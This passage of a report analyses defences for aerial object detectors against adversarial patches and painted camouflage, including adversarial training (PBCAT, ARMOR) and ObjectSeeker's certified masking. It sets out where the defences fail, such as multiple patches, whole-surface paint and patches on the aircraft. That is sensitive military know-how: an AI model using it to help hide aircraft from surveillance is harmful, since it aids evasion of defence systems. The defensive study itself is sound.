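| Adversarial, slight changes to every pixel | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| Adversarial, patches and slight changes (PBCAT) | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT's training included neither texture, so the last two columns show results for unseen attacks. Ten defences without adversarial training, including several that mask or filter out patches, each scored 6% or less against the textures.

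Training against slight changes to every pixel (the middle row) helped against both squares and clothing, which is surprising because nobody can make such changes with paint. But it hurt another detector design, FCOS, cutting AP against Thys's square from 54% to 30%, and PBCAT raised FCOS's AP only from 54% to 58%. Li and colleagues did not test the YOLO family, which most of the aircraft studies attacked.

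They consider digital tests sufficient because printed attacks are usually less effective than digital ones. *CBA*'s background pattern is a counterexample, since it reduced YOLOv3's performance far more in photographs of prints than in edited images. They also ran their detector on four videos of people in patterned clothing and report that it detected the people in most frames, but they give no count.

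### The allowed changes decide what the model learns

Li and colleagues also trained versions of the detector with fewer kinds of change:

| Changes allowed in training | Thys's square | Repeating texture | Camouflage texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Patches and slight changes everywhere | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| The same, using only the most sensitive parts of each patch | 77.6% | 63.3% | 56.4% |

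The last row shows the full method, which scores 60.2% against the repeating texture in another table in *PBCAT*. Training on square patches alone did not help the detector, even against a square patch.

Training with bigger patches weakened the defence against whole-surface attacks. In a version with 16 squares per patch, the selected squares covered about 8% of a square box. When the team raised this to 32%, AP against the repeating texture fell from 51% to 25%. The team suspects that such a large change destroys too much of the object for the model to learn from.

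The defender of an airfield has to make the same choices about the size, place, number and colour of the patterns to train against. Published patterns for aircraft differ in all four. Training against squares on the fuselage does not expose a model to strips on the concrete. Whole-surface paint needs its own tests, because an opponent can repaint vehicles as quickly as Russian crews changed from stripes to swirls.

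### The nearest aerial evidence

None of the studies described here measures adversarial training on aircraft seen from above, and the nearest results are for cars. *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection* (Chen and Chu, 2024), a review of attacks and defences, found no comprehensive investigation of the field.

*ARMOR* reports that adversarial training of a pretrained detector was "highly unstable" and gave bad results in every test, but it gives no numbers. Its training set had 780 images of one street from a fixed camera. An army with only a few hundred labelled images of its own airfields could run into the same problem.

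The team replaced both steps with simpler ones. They pasted patches of random pixels onto the cars, which requires no inner step, and blacked out everything outside the boxes so that the detector had to rely on the car itself. In a final round, they mixed in complete images. The table gives the cars' average score without a pattern, with a pattern computed on the original detector, and with a pattern computed by an attacker who had the defended model. The last column gives AP under that strongest attack.

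| Training | Clean score | Attacker lacks the defended model | Attacker has it | AP, attacker has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street images with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 95% |
| Random patches added | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 92% |
| Round with blacked-out backgrounds added | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 30% |
| Full method | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 97% |

The first and last rows differ greatly at the usual threshold of 0.50, where the average car drops out of the output without the defence but stays in with it. Measured by AP, though, the defence adds only two points. Even with an average score of 0.14, the cars still ranked above nearly everything else in the images, so an operator could have recovered most of them by lowering the threshold. That may work on one street with 63 test images, but it would be much harder on thousands of tiles of coastline because of the false alarms.

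The final round was necessary because, after training on blacked-out backgrounds alone, the detector produced many false boxes and its AP fell sharply (third row).

The attacker in the middle column is closest to one facing a secure server, but also had the defender's training images and the original detector. Li and colleagues report a similar benefit for detecting people. Two attacks designed to transfer between models almost stopped working against their detector.

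When a car had a printed pattern on its roof, the undefended detector gave it an average score of 0.01, the detector trained on street images gave it 0.38, and *ARMOR* gave it 0.75. In edited images with strips around the car, which attack the detector's use of the surroundings, *ARMOR*'s score was 0.78. The strongest of several attacks designed with knowledge of the defence lowered *ARMOR*'s average score to 0.48, just below the threshold.

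### The price on clean images

Adversarial training can make a detector less accurate when nobody is attacking it. *ARMOR* cites a 36% drop in clean mAP for a 2019 method. Recent methods lose much less, partly because they also train on unpatched objects. Li and colleagues give each object a 50% chance of a patch. *IPG* (2025) trains on equal parts clean and patched images, but still reports somewhat lower accuracy on clean images.

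A small loss can still matter, because most aircraft carry no pattern. On the photographs of people, PBCAT lost 0.8 points of clean AP and gained 40.3 points against Thys's square. Suppose an aircraft detector's recall changed by the same amounts, and let q be the share of aircraft that carry a pattern. Training then reduces the total number of missed aircraft only if:

40.3 · q > 0.8 · (1 − q)

This holds if q is above about 2%. Below that, the training would cause more misses among ordinary aircraft than it would prevent among hidden ones. An army might accept this anyway, since an opponent is likely to hide the aircraft that matter most.

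The loss in clean score also depends on the images. In the tests with slow, clear cars, *ARMOR* lowered the score only from 0.96 to 0.92. With motion-blurred toy cars, it fell from 0.95 to 0.65. The researchers suspect that the detector had come to rely more on the object's appearance, which blur changes. Haze or an unfamiliar satellite could conceivably change an aircraft's appearance too.

### How ObjectSeeker proves that an object stays visible

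Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack may always turn up. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, describe a certified defence that works with any ordinary detector and needs no retraining:

1. The software draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image.
2. For each line, it blacks out everything on one side and runs the detector on the rest, then does the same for the other side.
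3. It also runs the detector on the complete image.
4. It drops a box from a masked image if more than 60% of that box lies inside a box of the same class from the complete image.
5. It merges the remaining boxes that overlap heavily and adds them to the output.

In an invented example, an image is 100 pixels wide and has a line every 10 pixels. An aircraft fills columns 30 to 70, with a patch in columns 45 to 55.

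| Columns blacked out | Aircraft still visible | Patch still visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 | 50 to 70 | 50 to 55 |
| 50 to 100 | 30 to 50 | 45 to 50 |
| 0 to 60 | 60 to 70 | None |
| 40 to 100 | 30 to 40 | None |

The first two masks together cover the whole patch, but each leaves half of it visible. An attacker could design each half to hide the aircraft on its own, and the model would then miss the aircraft in both runs.

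With either of the last two masks, the detector receives the same pixels whatever the attacker painted. If the detector finds the aircraft in that masked image, it will find the aircraft for every pattern in that place. The software repeats this check for every position the patch could take, and also checks that the box would survive steps 4 and 5. The proof holds for an aircraft that passes every check.

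The proof also covers an attacker who has stolen the weights and knows the defence. It therefore doesn't depend on the server staying secure, which isn't true of any other defence discussed here.

### Certified results

Certified recall is the share of all real objects for which the proof succeeds. Xiang and colleagues measured it on two public sets of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO, for one square patch covering 1% of the image. They set the threshold so that the detector found 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in COCO.

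| Images and detector | Clean AP, without and with the defence | Patch far from the object | Patch close to it | Patch on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 94.3%, 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC, Swin | 93.9%, 92.6% | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 70.3%, 69.3% | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO, Swin | 69.6%, 68.9% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

Average precision on clean images falls by about one point. But when the patch is on the object, which is the case that matters most for an aircraft, the proof covers fewer than one object in four. The method can't rule out a patch that hides the others, though such a patch may not exist.

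The guarantee is also modest, because a box counts as a detection if it has the right class and covers any part of the object. That is enough for an alert that sends an analyst to the image, but it may not be enough for an accurate count. The operator also can't use certified recall to determine which aircraft in a new image are protected from being hidden, because the proof requires the true locations of the objects.

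### Small aircraft in large images

The published tests used no aerial images. In a tile of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel, a square patch covering 1% of the tile is 100 pixels, or 30 metres, wide. Whatever its pattern, it could cover most of an aircraft 35 metres across. Patch size also explains some of the low figures above, since 47.2% of the objects in COCO are smaller than the patch.

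A pattern 3.5 metres wide covers about 0.014% of the tile. Certified recall should be higher for such a small pattern, but the lines have to be close enough together. Xiang and colleagues used 30 lines in each direction, which would put them about 33 pixels apart. With a 12-pixel pattern in the middle of a 117-pixel aircraft, a mask that removes the pattern from one side leaves between 17% and 45% of the aircraft's width for the detector to recognise. A fighter 50 pixels long has about 22 clear pixels on each side of a pattern a tenth of its length, and that part may fall entirely between two lines. In the VOC tests, small objects had the lowest certified recall.

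More lines or smaller tiles would help but would require more computing. Thirty lines in each direction require 120 masked runs per tile plus one on the complete tile, so the invented server with 100,000 tiles a day would run its detector about 12 million times. Xiang and colleagues needed 40 milliseconds per image with eight graphics processors, ten lines in each direction and images shrunk to 640 pixels. At that speed, 100,000 tiles take a little over an hour, and 30 lines would take roughly three times as long. Shrinking the tiles would also shrink the aircraft in them. A ground station could manage this amount of computing, but Chen and Chu point out that aircraft carrying their own detectors have little computing power to spare.

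The assumption of a single patch is harder to accept. If an aircraft has one pattern near the nose, one near the tail and one on each wing, blacking out half the image will usually either leave at least one pattern visible or remove nearly the whole aircraft. The same problem arises for an aircraft in the middle of a crowded apron if its neighbours on every side carry patterns, because any half of the tile that shows part of it also shows some of theirs.

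Xiang and colleagues tested pairs of masks against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image. On 200 VOC images, certified recall was 5.1% with patches on the object, and they checked only a small sample of the possible patch positions. Even 40 masks make 780 pairs, and each further patch multiplies the number of combinations.

Whole-surface paint defeats the method, because a mask that removes all the paint also removes the aircraft. The proof therefore doesn't cover stripes from nose to tail or tyres laid along both wings.
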